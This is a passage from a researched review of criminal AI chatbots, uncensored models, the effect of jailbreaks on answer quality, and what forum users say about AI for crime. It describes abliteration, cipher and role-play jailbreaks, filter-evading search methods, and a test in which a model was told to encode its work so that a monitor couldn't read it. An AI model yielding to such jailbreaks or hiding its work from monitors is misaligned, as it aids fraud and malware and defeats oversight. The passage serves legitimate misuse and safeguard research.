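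Unit 42, the research arm of the security company Palo Alto Networks, however, describes some of these services as a dedicated commercial effort and not merely jailbroken versions of public models. The disagreement may be smaller than it seems, since a seller can put real work into hosting, payment and support for a model that someone else gave away.

### Counting uncensored models

In *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2025) tried to count the uncensored models available on Hugging Face. The site hosted more than 700,000 language models by June 2024. Just installing them all on one computer, at ten minutes each, would take 13 years, so the researchers relied mainly on the publishers' descriptions.

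The researchers searched for 15 terms such as "uncensored" and for the names of 41 mainstream models. Together with some models from a directory and from existing chat services, this gave them 17,104 models to check. Many descriptions don't mention whether a model refuses requests, but they name the older model it came from or the data used to train it. The researchers used these details to build a family tree of the models. They labelled 2,436 models in it, half uncensored and half with safety training, and trained a program to classify the rest from each model's description and relatives. For example, a model made by training an uncensored one further on toxic text was probably uncensored too.

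The program classed 11,598 of the 17,104 models as uncensored. To check these labels, the researchers sent 55 harmful requests to 84 of these models and to 22 that the program had classed as censored. They counted a request as answered if the reply contained none of 227 common refusal phrases. The uncensored models answered 69% of the requests, compared with 23% for the censored ones. The researchers report that all 84 were uncensored, although on average these models refused nearly a third of the requests.

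In the same test, models that hobbyists had trained on toxic data, or on data with the refusals removed, answered 78% of requests, while the originals answered 21%. A newer method, abliteration, finds the pattern of activity inside a model that leads to a refusal and removes it without further training. It raised the rate from 13% to 68%. Scripts for doing this are public, and six of them are credited for 180 of the 548 abliterated models. Once one person has modified a model, anyone else can download the result.

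The total of 11,598 greatly overstates how many different models there are. About three-quarters are compressed copies, which add no new abilities but store a model's numbers less precisely so that it can run on a cheaper computer.

### What counts as uncensored

A bigger problem is that the study counts any model as "uncensored" if it lacks proper safeguards and can therefore produce harmful content, whether someone removed its refusals or it never had any. The most downloaded of these models, with almost 20 million downloads, is Mistral-7B-v0.1. It is a base model, which has learned to continue a text but has not had the further training that makes a chatbot. Companies and researchers download base models to build all sorts of ordinary products.

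Lin, Li and colleagues report an average of 15,461 downloads per model, or about 179 million in total. Seven general-purpose models from Mistral and EleutherAI (the group behind GPT-J), none of them a hobbyist's attempt to remove a guardrail, account for about 73 million of these downloads, or 40%.

Including base models is defensible, since a criminal can use one, as WormGPT's creator did. The broad definition works reasonably well for measuring what is available, but download counts don't show how many people wanted a model without refusals, let alone how many wanted one for crime.

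The study also treats erotic role-play and storytelling as cybercriminal activities, alongside hacking and writing malicious code. Publishers describe 3,446 of the models as suited to explicit role-play and only 413, fewer than 4%, as suited to attacking computer systems. The researchers also found 52 websites that ran on these models, of which 37 offered erotic role-play and ten offered help with hacking or malicious code.

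Muah.AI, one of the role-play sites, is a paid service built on free work, with subscriptions starting at $19.99 a month. Users' discussions showed that two of its models were renamed versions of Dolphin, a free uncensored model. The researchers think the site renamed them to hide where they came from. About a quarter of the uncensored models behind the 52 websites had licences that didn't allow commercial use, so publishers can't rely on licence terms to keep sellers away.

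### Free substitutes on criminal forums

The researchers also searched Hack Forums, XSS.is and BreachForums for the names of uncensored models. They collected 16,106 listings and, after checking them, kept the 32 that were about these models. Twenty of those promoted chatbots or other applications, including WormGPT.

In the other 12 posts, experienced users explained how to build a private substitute for a commercial criminal chatbot. One shared a script for a self-hosted "DarkGPT" and a list of free models that would run in it. These posts are the most direct evidence in the study that hobbyists' work reaches criminals. They also hurt sellers because a reader who follows the instructions no longer needs a subscription.

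Twelve posts is a small number, although a search for model names would miss any guide that didn't name a model. The posts also don't show whether anyone followed the instructions or used the result to commit a crime.

Later evidence suggests this exchange has grown. Hughes and colleagues found that after late 2024, jailbreaks for mainstream chatbots became hard to find and usually stopped working within a week. Forum users began sharing well-established jailbreaks for offline models instead. An offline model changes only if its owner updates it, so an old public prompt can keep working on it indefinitely.

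In its 2026 review, ReliaQuest found entire threads where forum members collect and rank uncensored models. When someone on a Russian-language forum asked about jailbreak prompts, another user recommended uncensored models instead. ReliaQuest's examples of popular choices include Dolphin, Qwen and Mistral, the last two of which are model families from large companies. As in the 2025 study, some of the models that criminals call uncensored were not hobby projects.

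ReliaQuest reports that jailbreaks for Claude, Grok and ChatGPT still circulate on these forums in 2026 but have become less reliable. Hughes and colleagues report that the methods have grown more elaborate. One post from the second quarter of 2026 described combining two companies' models with a program for analysing software. The method looks like the work of someone with technical experience rather than text copied from a public website, but Hughes and colleagues don't trace where the idea came from.

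Criminals have their own experience of manipulating people, which is relevant to jailbreaking. In late 2025, a forum user called jailbreaking a form of social engineering, the term for such manipulation, and advised others to approach a forbidden subject gradually. Hobbyists use the same approach, but anyone who has persuaded a bank employee to reset a password could work it out independently.

Material also moves from sellers to the public. XXXGPT's seller put a free demo on Poe, where ordinary users could try it. Lin and colleagues then published all 182 recovered prompts, including the three from paid services, so that developers could improve their filters. Trim also gave away a guide to jailbreaking Claude before selling anything. These releases make the origin of any particular prompt harder to establish, but they don't show that hobbyists depend on criminals.

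### Should people publish jailbreaks?

People who object to publishing jailbreaks argue that it saves criminals from having to develop or buy them. EscapeGPT is their best example from the paid market, and the appendix to the *Malla* study shows that many free prompts were good enough to replace a paid service. Publication matters most for people who can't write a jailbreak themselves.

The usual defence of publishing jailbreaks is that it exposes weaknesses so that developers can fix them. Developers did read the early public collections. Two of the three little-known prompts that survived OpenAI's apparent patch in 2023 came from Discord, where some users discouraged public posting. Three prompts are a tiny sample, but the result fits the idea that secrecy helps a jailbreak keep working. A criminal with a private jailbreak would benefit if nobody else published it.

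Hughes and colleagues found that jailbreaks now last only days, which also helps the defence because it limits how long a criminal can use a published one. But their study doesn't separate fixes prompted by public posts from general improvements in training and filters. A hobbyist could also report a jailbreak privately, which would let the developer fix it without giving everyone a copy, though outsiders would then find it harder to check whether the developer had done anything.

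The other main defence is that criminals would manage without hobbyists' prompts. Untrained volunteers in Yu and colleagues' experiment could write jailbreaks, Trend Micro saw criminals writing their own, and the sellers of Evil-GPT and WolfGPT didn't need jailbreaks. This is a strong argument against blaming hobbyists for the existence of criminal chatbots, but a weaker argument that publication makes no difference, since copying a working prompt is still quicker than inventing one.

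Developers can fix the problem in ChatGPT but not in a model that people have already downloaded, a distinction that much of this debate overlooks. Once someone publishes an uncensored model, or a jailbreak that works on an offline one, criminals can keep using it indefinitely. Hugging Face could delete every model in the 2025 study, but a third of them had already spread to other hosting sites. Publishing can still be defended on the grounds that criminals have alternatives, which is a fairly good argument as long as companies and research groups keep releasing base models that were never trained to refuse. Even so, a hobbyist's version may save a criminal the trouble of turning a base model into a usable chatbot.

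Researchers also have to decide what to publish. Lin, Li and colleagues plan to release their list of uncensored models and a catalogue of the applications that use them. Hosting sites could use the list to find models that break their rules, and two of the sites have promised to act on the findings. But someone looking for a free substitute for WormGPT could also use the list.

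## How well do the tools work when researchers test them?

A chatbot can produce code that looks like malware but doesn't work, and researchers have seldom run the output to check. Lin and colleagues did the most thorough tests, in September and October 2023. Their results are now mainly of historical interest, because nearly all the services they tested used GPT-3.5 or older OpenAI models.

### Code, emails and web pages in 2023

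The researchers took 31 requests from sellers' advertisements and sent each one three times to each of the nine services they had obtained. They tested the 198 free bots on the same requests. Twenty-one requests asked for malicious programs in Python, C or C++, five for phishing emails and five for phishing pages.

The checks were much the same as those used to select the free bots. Code compiles if software can translate it into a form a computer can run. For Python, this checks for little more than grammatical errors. The researchers used a formula to judge whether the emails were readable. The percentages below are shares of all replies, so a refusal counts as a failure.

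| Tool | Price | Code compiled | Email readable | Page opened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EscapeGPT | $64.98 a month | 67% | 50% | 100% |
| DarkGPT | $0.78 for 50 messages | 65% | 87% | 33% |
| Evil-GPT | $10 | 57% | 93% | 20% |
| WolfGPT | $150 | 52% | 100% | 13% |
| Average free bot on FlowGPT | Free | 30% | 21% | 20% |
| CodeGPT | 10 forum tokens | 29% | 27% | 13% |
| Average free bot on Poe | Free | 26% | 21% | 21% |
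| BadGPT | $120 a month | 22% | 13% | 13% |
| FreedomGPT | $10 for 100 messages | 21% | 87% | 0% |
| MakerGPT | 10 forum tokens | 11% | 0% | 13% |
| XXXGPT | $90 a month | 5% | 0% | 27% |

Four services wrote code that compiled much more often than the average free bot's, and the other five did about the same or worse. The free bots varied a lot, though, and the best of them probably came close to the leading services. The comparison slightly favours the free bots because the researchers had excluded any that never gave a usable reply.

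Price was a poor guide to quality. BadGPT and XXXGPT were among the most expensive subscriptions and did badly, while DarkGPT charged less than two cents a message and came second for code. None of the four best services still worked by March 2024.

The low scores have different causes. Only 14% of XXXGPT's replies to the programming requests contained code in the expected format, so its jailbreak probably failed most of the time. FreedomGPT, which ran on an uncensored model, rarely refused and supplied code 90% of the time, but less than a quarter of that code compiled.

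Most of the code that compiled also got past VirusTotal, a website that checks files with many antivirus products. None of EscapeGPT's programs set off a warning, and only one of DarkGPT's did. Two security professionals then examined 30 programs and 30 phishing pages that had passed every check. Four of the programs and three of the pages were harmless. The other programs included ones for deleting files, stealing browser cookies and giving an attacker remote control of a computer.

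This shows that the services could write malicious code, but not that the code would have escaped detection on a victim's computer. Antivirus software can also react to what a program does while running, which a scan of the file may not reveal.

WolfGPT did best at evading spam filters. Two-thirds of its replies were readable emails that got past the researchers' filter, while no other service exceeded 27%. Its emails averaged 67 words, compared with 196 for the other services, so they contained fewer of the words the filter treats as suspicious. This helps a spammer, but it doesn't make the emails more persuasive.

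### Attacks on specific flaws

Some advertisements promised exploits, programs that take advantage of a flaw in software. The researchers asked the services to exploit two published flaws in VICIdial, an open-source system for call centres. Both flaws allowed SQL injection, in which an attacker enters database commands into a field meant for ordinary text.

The services produced 50 exploits, 22 of which compiled. The researchers ran those 22 against a working copy of VICIdial, and none of them changed or exposed any data. Only five contained an SQL injection. Many of the others printed a description of the flaw or downloaded the web page about it.

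This was a hard test for the models of the time. The requests gave little more than a link to a description of the flaw, and GPT-3.5's training data ended in September 2021, before either flaw was published. The failures show that the services couldn't attack an unfamiliar flaw with so little information, but not whether the same models could have written an exploit from a full technical description. A current service with web search could look up that description.

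The researchers then entered the attacks from the 22 programs, and from another 17 written for a flaw in Siemens equipment, into WebGoat, a training platform that is deliberately easy to break into. Seven of the 39 worked, all from XXXGPT and BadGPT. These two tools had done poorly in the general programming test, so the share of code that compiles is not a reliable measure of how useful a tool is to an attacker. Lin and colleagues describe the successful attacks as basic and not tailored to a particular product.

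### How convincing was the phishing?

To test the phishing on people, the researchers paid 83 adults in the United States a dollar each to judge nine emails and nine web pages. Each person saw a random mix of AI-written phishing, phishing from before the release of GPT-3.5, and legitimate material. For each item, they said whether they thought it was phishing, with "sort of" as a third option.

| What participants saw | Emails called phishing | Web pages called phishing |
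|---|---|---|
| AI-written phishing | 78% | 73% |
| Older phishing | 69% | 58% |
| Legitimate material | 37% | 45% |

(The study gives 39.2% for legitimate emails, but its own count of 93 out of 250 comes to 37.2%.)

The AI-written phishing emails were easier to spot than the older ones. Allowing for the roughly 15% of emails that participants were undecided about, they accepted about 7% of the AI-written phishing emails as genuine, compared with about 16% of the older ones.

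The type of scam may explain much of the difference. Participants often said that urgent requests made them suspicious, and about 77% of the AI-written emails urgently asked for something such as account details or a transfer of money, compared with only 30% of the older phishing emails. Most of the other older emails invited the reader to reply, phone a number or open an attached document. The requests used to generate the AI-written emails came from sellers' advertisements, so a criminal who asked for a subtler scam might have got a more convincing email.

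The setting was also artificial. Participants knew to look for phishing, which probably made them more suspicious than they would be at work, but they couldn't see sender addresses or web addresses, which often give phishing away. They wrongly flagged more than a third of the legitimate emails. Those emails came from the archive of Enron, an energy company that collapsed in 2001, so some may have looked odd out of context. The study measured suspicion, not whether anyone would have clicked a link or sent money.

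The researchers also searched for signs that criminals had used the services' output. They found no close match among 71 recent phishing emails and 36,343 phishing pages, and nobody had previously submitted the malicious programs the services generated to VirusTotal. But a chatbot rarely answers the same request twice in the same words, so such a search would miss most real use.

### WormGPT 4, KawaiiGPT and Luciferus

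Tests of newer services have been much less thorough. In late 2025, Unit 42 examined WormGPT 4, one of several products using the old name. It cost $50 a month or $220 for permanent access. The researchers asked it for a script to lock all the PDF files on a Windows computer. It returned one that used strong encryption, searched the whole main drive by default, and had an option to send files out through Tor. It also wrote a ransom note that gave the victim 72 hours to pay before the price doubled.

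Unit 42 calls the script "functional" but does not report running it. Someone with experience can often tell from reading a script whether it is likely to work, but a small mistake can still keep it from working. Even a working script would be only part of a ransomware attack, because the attacker still has to break into the victim's network.

The same researchers tested KawaiiGPT, which is free and often took them less than five minutes to set up. It wrote a phishing email from an imaginary bank, with a link whose address contained the word "fake", so a criminal would have to edit it before sending it. It also wrote a script that searches a Windows computer for saved emails and sends them to the attacker. Another script logged in to a second Linux computer and ran commands there. This is useful to an intruder who already has a working login, but system administrators do much the same thing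 with the same free software.

Here too, the account covers only what the chatbot wrote and includes no results from running it. Unit 42 describes several of the scripts as basic or rudimentary. It also argues that the two tools let novices carry out attacks that used to require expertise, but no novice tried to carry out an attack in the tests.

Unit 42 suggests that KawaiiGPT's attack code may be less sophisticated than WormGPT 4's. But the two chatbots got different programming tasks, so the comparison is weak evidence of what a customer gets for $50. The only task both got was writing a ransom note, and the results were very similar. Both notes included the phrase "military-grade encryption" and a 72-hour deadline.

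The security firm Sophos tested Luciferus, the subscription chatbot that appeared on a hacking forum in August 2026. Markovic reports that the researchers asked its cheapest tier for a simple remote access trojan, a program that lets an attacker control someone else's computer. Luciferus replied with an explanation in Russian, followed by source code. Sophos did not run or verify the code.

That one reply supports the seller's claim that Luciferus answers direct requests for malware, but not the claim that it runs on the seller's own 120-billion-parameter model. Sophos thinks, with low confidence, that it may be built on Qwen, the open-weight family from the Chinese company Alibaba. The price is also unclear, because the forum post lists subscriptions at $35, $55 and $75 a month, while the website lists three with different names at $22, $34.75 and $47.14.

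Sophos' *Devil's advocate?* says that uncensored AI lowers the technical barrier to cybercrime. That is plausible, but one untested program, Luciferus, is weak evidence for it. A test would also need to put the same request to a free alternative, to see whether Luciferus gives buyers anything they couldn't already get.

### Does a jailbreak make the answers worse?

A jailbreak can get a model to answer and still leave the answer wrong. Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, measured this loss as a share of the model's normal accuracy:

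jailbreak tax = (normal accuracy − accuracy when jailbroken) ÷ normal accuracy

If a model normally gets 80% of questions right but only 60% when jailbroken, the tax is 25%. The calculation leaves out refusals, so it measures the quality of the answers but not how often the jailbreak gets an answer.

Harmful answers are hard to grade, because judging them takes expertise and there is often no agreed correct answer. The researchers therefore made models refuse harmless questions. They instructed or trained versions of Llama 3.1, Meta's open-weight model, to refuse questions about biology or mathematics. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, they reworded school maths problems to mention subjects such as bombs and drug trafficking, which triggered the model's own guardrails. They then applied eight kinds of jailbreak and checked the answers.

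The loss depended heavily on the method. Jailbreaks that used a second model to keep rewriting the request reduced accuracy in mathematics by as much as 92%. Showing the model many examples of forbidden questions being answered did little damage to its answers, but often failed to get an answer. On Claude, the largest loss was 26%.

In one problem about drug smuggling, the jailbroken model gave a detailed explanation but answered seven kilograms when the correct answer was 20. A customer who asks a chatbot for malware because they can't program would have difficulty noticing a mistake in the code.

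Nikolić and colleagues found that jailbreaking cost larger Llama models about as much capability as smaller ones. Research on newer models suggests otherwise. In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested 28 jailbreaks on Anthropic's Claude models, using five sets of harmless biology questions. For each jailbreak, they tried ten ways of phrasing the request and kept the best result, as a determined attacker might. The table shows averages across the five sets.

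| Model | Normal accuracy | Accuracy when jailbroken | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5 | 61% | 41% | 33% |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 70% | 57% | 19% |
| Opus 4.5 | 78% | 68% | 12% |
| Opus 4.6, maximum thinking | 84% | 76% | 8% |

More than half of Opus 4.6's loss came from one set of questions about planning laboratory work with DNA. Without that set, the average loss was about 3.5%. Jailbroken Opus 4.6 did better than unjailbroken Sonnet 4.5 on every set. If the same holds for programming, a criminal could get better answers from a jailbroken leading model than from a weaker model that never refuses.

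The two studies don't necessarily contradict each other, because they used different models and jailbreaks. Nineteen of Zhu and colleagues' 28 jailbreaks hid the question in a code or cipher. Weaker models often couldn't decode it, which explains much of their drop in performance. Jailbreaks based on role-play or false instructions usually reduced the stronger models' performance by less than 10%. Most of the hidden prompts that researchers have recovered from criminal wrappers use these methods, so they probably make a strong model's answers only slightly worse.

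However, the study measured the quality of the answers separately from whether a jailbreak got past the guardrails. Most of the 28 jailbreaks did not defeat the filters Anthropic was using, and those that did usually made the answers worse. On 25 harmful biology requests, some complex ciphers got past the filters between 52% and 92% of the time, but they reduced the models' accuracy by about a third. A jailbreak that posed as a government safety drill succeeded 84% of the time on two of the three models tested and reduced accuracy by 10% to 14%. Only Boundary Point Jailbreaking, an automated method that searches for text the filters fail to recognise, combined a high success rate with very little loss of accuracy. It got past the filters at least 92% of the time and reduced Opus 4.6's accuracy on the harmless questions by only 2%, but it takes much more effort than copying a prompt from a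 forum.

The loss in performance was larger when the model had to carry out a long task by itself. In a preliminary test, nine jailbreaks reduced the performance of a version of Opus 4.6 without refusal training by an average of 40% on biology research tasks. The researchers had told the model to encode its work so that a monitor couldn't read it, but it often went back to plain text. A better-designed attack might reduce performance less. Jailbreaks could still impair agents sold for crime more than they impair chatbots, but nobody appears to have measured this for hacking or fraud.

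Anthropic ran these tests on its own models, but the conclusion is awkward for the company. Zhu and colleagues advise developers not to assume that a jailbroken model will be much less capable.

### Trials with novices

Good answers help a criminal only if the criminal can use them. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies the risks of advanced AI, commissioned the research organisation RAND to test how much AI helps people with limited hacking skills. RAND's *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* describes a trial, held between September 2025 and January 2026, in which 157 participants were randomly assigned to attempt hacking challenges with or without AI. Without random assignment, the more skilled or enthusiastic people might have chosen the AI, and their results would have made it look more useful than it is.

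The participants generally struggled even with AI, according to RAND's follow-up study, *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, by Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026). The improvement from AI was not statistically significant, and people with access to AI almost never solved the harder challenges. A trial of 157 people can miss a small effect, so AI may still have helped slightly. But the trial is better evidence about novices than a security firm's screenshots, because participants had to complete the tasks.

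The result may already be out of date. Sperisen and colleagues compared human performance with that of AI agents and concluded that the agents of April 2026 made hacking possible for many more people than the language models of 2025 had. An agent can run a program, read the error and try again, so a novice has fewer steps to get stuck on. Newer models are stronger still. *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that two OpenAI models beat the institute's most difficult simulated network. To use such a model, a criminal would still have to get past its guardrails.

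Results from hacking contests are more mixed. Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers* describes NeuroGrid, a three-day contest on the training platform Hack The Box that compared 120 teams using AI agents with 958 human-only teams on 36 challenges. Overall, the AI-assisted teams completed challenges at a significantly higher rate. IT Brief's *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (2026) reports that the benefits went mainly to experienced teams, while less skilled teams had weaker results.

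This suggests that AI can be more useful to people who know enough to direct it and notice its mistakes, which is the opposite of what sellers promise beginners. But teams registered as either AI-assisted or human-only, so the groups may have differed in skill or motivation before they started. The contest is therefore weaker evidence of AI's effect than RAND's trial.

*Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?* (2026) describes a researcher with a background in systems engineering but no hacking experience who solved four of five contest challenges using a set of AI hacking tools. Her result shows that a technically educated beginner can succeed with AI, but not how much the AI helped, because she was a single case and nobody could observe how she would have done on the same challenges without it.

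None of these studies compares a paid criminal service with a free jailbreak, and none involves fraud. RAND's trial compared AI with no AI, but most potential customers of a criminal service already have an ordinary chatbot. To measure what the service adds, researchers would have to randomly assign novices to an ordinary chatbot, a free jailbreak or the paid service, and give every group the same tasks.

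## What do criminals say on forums about using these tools?

Posts about criminal chatbots on open forums are mostly requests, speculation and complaints. In March 2026, Hughes and colleagues at the Cambridge Cybercrime Centre published the most thorough study of these posts, and they later added data up to 10 July.

### How the Cambridge researchers chose what to read

The centre's archive covers forums that anyone can join, on subjects from hacking to video game cheating. The researchers searched it for terms such as "GPT", "Claude", "prompt" and "model", and kept the whole thread if any post matched. After they removed threads that began before November 2022, 97,895 remained, the latest from December 2025. Many probably have little to do with AI, since "model" can also mean a car or a person in a photograph.

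Two researchers sorted 3,203 of these threads by theme. They picked 300 at random and another 300 from clusters of threads on similar subjects. They found the remaining 2,603 by using a language model on their own computers to look for "vibe coding", which means describing a program in plain language and letting AI write it. About a fifth of the threads found this way were irrelevant. These threads were also misleading on their own, because they were mostly long coding discussions and left out more common uses of AI. The other two samples covered a wider range of uses, and one of the researchers read more than 20,000 further discussions.

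This makes the study good for learning what kinds of things people say, but poor for measuring how often they say them. Outsiders can't look up the posts because the researchers didn't name the forums and altered every quotation, though other academics can apply for the data.

### Many requests and few success stories

Until late 2024, sellers advertised new criminal chatbots on most major forums. Members often asked for free access. Others speculated about the future of AI hacking or posted conversations in which a chatbot discussed crime, usually in very general terms.

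Forum members rarely described doing anything with the chatbots. Those who wanted code said they couldn't get anything usable without a lot of expert guidance. Hughes and colleagues found no significant evidence of beginners using these services to learn hacking or to build working tools. Despite its press coverage, WormGPT never came up in 25 or more threads in a single period, apparently a month.

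The researchers think much of the appeal is social. Newcomers to hacking forums have long bought trivial criminal services or installed Kali Linux, a version of Linux that comes with hacking tools, partly to feel they belong. Playing with a chatbot that talks about crime may serve the same purpose. If so, a service could attract thousands of sign-ups without helping many people commit crimes.

Forum discussion of criminal chatbots has declined since early 2024, and members have mostly turned to jailbreaking mainstream models. The decline alone doesn't show that the chatbots failed. Talk about using AI to mass-produce web articles also fell steadily, and Hughes and colleagues suggest that it fell because people had shared their methods, got them working and had less left to discuss. But the article writers reported successes before their discussion declined, while users of criminal chatbots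 hardly ever reported any.

### Experienced users gained more than beginners

Forum members found ordinary chatbots more useful, mainly for routine programming. One spent an hour trying ten scripts for downloading emails from a server, none of which did quite what he wanted. ChatGPT then wrote one that worked the first time. Many of these stories were about people's day jobs or hobbies rather than crime.

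Forum members repeatedly said users needed to know some programming to ask for the right thing and notice mistakes. When someone posted a guide to disguising malware from antivirus software with DeepSeek's help, another member replied that opponents like this would make a security analyst's job very easy. The researchers found no credible accounts of AI finding a new software flaw or making a remote access trojan harder to detect. Beginners got little from AI coding tools that they couldn't already get from ready-made scripts.

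AI made more difference to schemes that need a lot of text or pictures. People used it to fill websites that earn money from advertising, write e-books to sell, and run romance scams. One scammer described answering victims in a cloned voice and using a fake face on video calls with especially suspicious ones. Even these schemes took a lot of manual work, and many earned little.

### Why the researchers think guardrails help

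Hughes and colleagues concluded that guardrails make it harder to use AI for crime on a large scale, and acknowledged that this might seem surprising because their paper is so critical of the AI industry. Their main evidence is that jailbreaks for mainstream chatbots became scarce and short-lived after late 2024. The offline models that users turned to instead were slower, gave worse answers and needed better hardware.

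The argument is more about making misuse laborious than preventing it. A determined person can still find a jailbreak and get an answer. But someone who wants to automate thousands of messages needs a method that keeps working and must repair the system whenever a jailbreak fails. If that happens every week, the scheme may not be worth running.

Hughes and colleagues also cite services that sell fake nude pictures. In spring 2023, a forum user was offering to make one of any woman for a dollar. They take such services as a sign that ordinary users couldn't easily make the pictures themselves. They contrast this with Grok's image generator, which let untrained users make sexualised pictures of real people in early 2026. They suggest that researchers could track the prices of these services to see whether guardrails are working.

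The prices would be hard to interpret because a dollar also pays for computing time and saves the customer from setting up an image model. People might therefore buy pictures even if there were no guardrails. The evidence about jailbreaks is better, though people are more likely to complain about a method that has stopped working than to post about one that still works.

ReliaQuest reached a similar conclusion from its review of forums in 2026. A user on a Russian-language forum complained that the censorship of GPT models grew stronger with every update and had long since made them unusable. ReliaQuest argues that imperfect guardrails are still worthwhile because they can push criminals towards less capable models.

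Guardrails can do little to stop requests that look harmless. A fraudster who needs a script to sort emails can ask for one, and forum members valued this kind of help most.

### Claude and the first half of 2026

The researchers read 575 of the 175,290 threads in the extended sample. That sample covers only seven more months than the first but has about 77,000 more threads, an average of about 11,000 for each added month, compared with about 2,600 a month before. Hughes and colleagues don't explain the increase. Some of it may come from changes in which forums the centre collected, or from older threads that later received an AI-related post.

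The forum members who started using Claude from January onward mostly used it to write the ordinary software that an illegal business needs. Beginners complained that they still couldn't get anything useful without expertise. Complaints that AI-written programs were hard to maintain also became more common.

People often announced that they had finished a project with AI's help, then complained that they couldn't make money from it. Others reported falling prices and a shortage of freelance work. The researchers describe AI-assisted coding as a new baseline, since it gives little advantage once everyone has it.

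Hughes and colleagues take the growing complexity of jailbreaks as a sign that the companies' defences were working fairly well, but demand for jailbreaks continued. When Anthropic was about to release two new Claude models in June, ZeroFox saw a member of the Russian-language forum Exploit ask whether anyone had tested a jailbreak on them. The same person said cheap jailbreak prompts were on sale through Telegram.

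Some members now asked for AI agents, but mainly to do dull administrative work or run fake social media accounts. Members of the forums most devoted to programming looked for signs of AI-written code and disapproved of it as a breach of their craft's standards.

### What members of vetted forums say

Hughes and colleagues compare their results with an earlier study of more exclusive forums, *What hackers talk about when they talk about AI* (Dupont, Whelan and Paquette, 2026). It examined posts from January to July 2025 on 21 forums, including Exploit, XSS and RAMP, which admit members only by invitation or after vetting. The security company Flare Systems supplied the data. Its AI search tool returned 12,707 threads about AI and its malicious uses, and the researchers kept the 163 they judged relevant. They left out threads about pornography and automated cryptocurrency trading, and long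 lists of free tools.

The researchers rated about 40% of the conversations as technically basic and 32% as expert, so they weren't only studying beginners. Mainstream tools came up in 61 threads, with ChatGPT in 32 of them, DeepSeek in 17 and Claude in 12. Criminal products came up in 50 threads, and WormGPT, the best known, came up in 13. Of the 27 criminal products that members named, 21 appeared only once or twice.

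Many forum members distrusted these products. When someone asked where to download DarkGPT, another member said it sounded like marketing aimed at newcomers. A user on the dark-web forum Dread warned people to avoid FraudGPT and WormGPT, calling them scams. Others worried that a seller could hide a backdoor in an AI tool and use it to take whatever customers had stolen.

Experienced forum members also worried about mainstream chatbots because they believed that OpenAI and Anthropic cooperated with the police. They advised one another to remove names and other identifying details from their prompts.

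Dupont and colleagues concluded that criminals were still experimenting with AI out of curiosity. Like the Cambridge researchers, they found AI more promising for fraud than for writing malware. But members of the vetted forums had more ambitious ideas, such as training scam staff by having them practise on a chatbot, or using an agent to negotiate with ransomware victims. On Exploit, a seller advertised an AI caller that could phone victims in several languages and ask for the one-time codes that protect their bank accounts. The advertisement suggests that the Cambridge archive misses part of the market, though it doesn't show that the caller works.

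The study's counts are a poor measure of how common any view is, because the researchers chose the threads with an AI search and their own judgement. They also warn that some posts may come from undercover security analysts, who have to join discussions to keep their cover.

### A count of posts on Dread

In *All the Pieces Matter!*, Sundriyal, Raharja and colleagues (2026) give a better idea of how much of the conversation on one forum, Dread, is about AI. They collected all 373,024 posts and comments from nine fraud-related sections between February 2018 and January 2026 and searched them for 32 terms such as ChatGPT, Claude, deepfake and WormGPT.

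| Subject of the section | Posts and comments mentioning AI | Share of the section |
|---|---|---|
| Hacking | 682 | 1.04% |
| Fraud methods | 286 | 0.17% |
| Stolen cards and data | 96 | 0.09% |
| Forged identity documents | 30 | 0.18% |
| Bank fraud | 3 | 0.05% |
| Money laundering | 5 | 0.04% |
| Total | 1,102 | 0.30% |

WormGPT, FraudGPT and three similar names came up 109 times in eight years, or about three times in every 10,000 posts and comments. Sundriyal and colleagues call this a measurable presence, but it is very small. They also write that generative AI "saturates" the communities where people share knowledge, which is hard to reconcile with its share of about 1% even in the hacking section.

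The true shares are somewhat higher, because the list of search terms doesn't include "AI" by itself and the search would miss a post that used only that term. The shares would also be higher for recent years alone, since nearly five of the eight years came before ChatGPT. But many of these posts could be questions, jokes or links to the news, so a mention isn't evidence of use.

In the hacking section, posts about AI received no more comments than other posts from the same period. By this measure, AI had become an ordinary subject there. Posts about AI attracted more comments in the section on stolen cards, where people rarely mentioned it.

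### Where security firms see more danger

Sophos and ReliaQuest agree with the academics on the main points. Sophos found curiosity, scepticism and many unverified claims about AI-made malware. One forum's administrator described a tool for hiding malware, supposedly improved with Claude's help, in almost the same words that someone else had used on X the day before. So even a trusted member's post may not describe their own experience.

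In one thread ReliaQuest read, forum members discussed why nobody had made a good AI hacker. They blamed the cost, the models' mistakes, and limits on how much information a model could handle at once. The two technical reasons have become less convincing since two OpenAI models beat the UK AI Security Institute's hardest test.

Both firms also noticed criminals hiring people to help them with AI. Since January 2026, Sophos has seen more recruiters looking for people who can make AI work for them, including some recruiters who previously advertised for programmers and scammers. ReliaQuest found someone offering to build complete AI products for between $1,500 and more than $8,000, and several members volunteered when another user wanted an AI call centre. This is consistent with the Cambridge findings, because criminals would have less reason to pay specialists to set up AI if it removed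 the need for skill.

Rapid7 is more alarmed. It says AI lets more people do work that used to need experience or outside help. It describes FraudGPT as a lasting part of the underground economy and says most buyers use it to organise a fraud from start to finish, but it offers no accounts from buyers to support this. Cisco Talos couldn't get a working login from FraudGPT's seller, and the forum member cited by Dupont and colleagues called the service a scam. Rapid7 itself calls the wider market volatile and prone to hype.

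Some of the disagreement may arise because the sources focus on different kinds of crime. Rapid7's examples are mainly language tasks, such as writing phishing emails, translating messages and sorting through stolen documents. A beginner can check an email by reading it, but can't check malware the same way. The strongest evidence in the Cambridge study is about programming, and Hughes and colleagues acknowledge that the forums they studied reveal little about professional fraud against companies and consumers. Rapid7 could therefore be right about phishing even if AI does little to help beginners hack.

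Estimates of how much criminals talk about AI also differ enormously. Flashpoint, a company that monitors criminal communities, reports more than 22 million posts discussing or advertising AI for crime in the first half of 2026, or about 120,000 a day. In late 2025, Flare was collecting about 150,000 posts a day on all subjects from 170 forums and 29 marketplaces, so much of Flashpoint's total probably comes from the chat channels it also monitors. Like Halcyon's count of posts, Flashpoint's total is weak evidence of how many people use AI, let alone how many find it useful.

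### Would successful criminals say so?

The Cambridge researchers base their argument partly on a lack of evidence. If beginners had made real gains, the forums should have contained more boasts, guides and tools for sale, but the researchers found very few.

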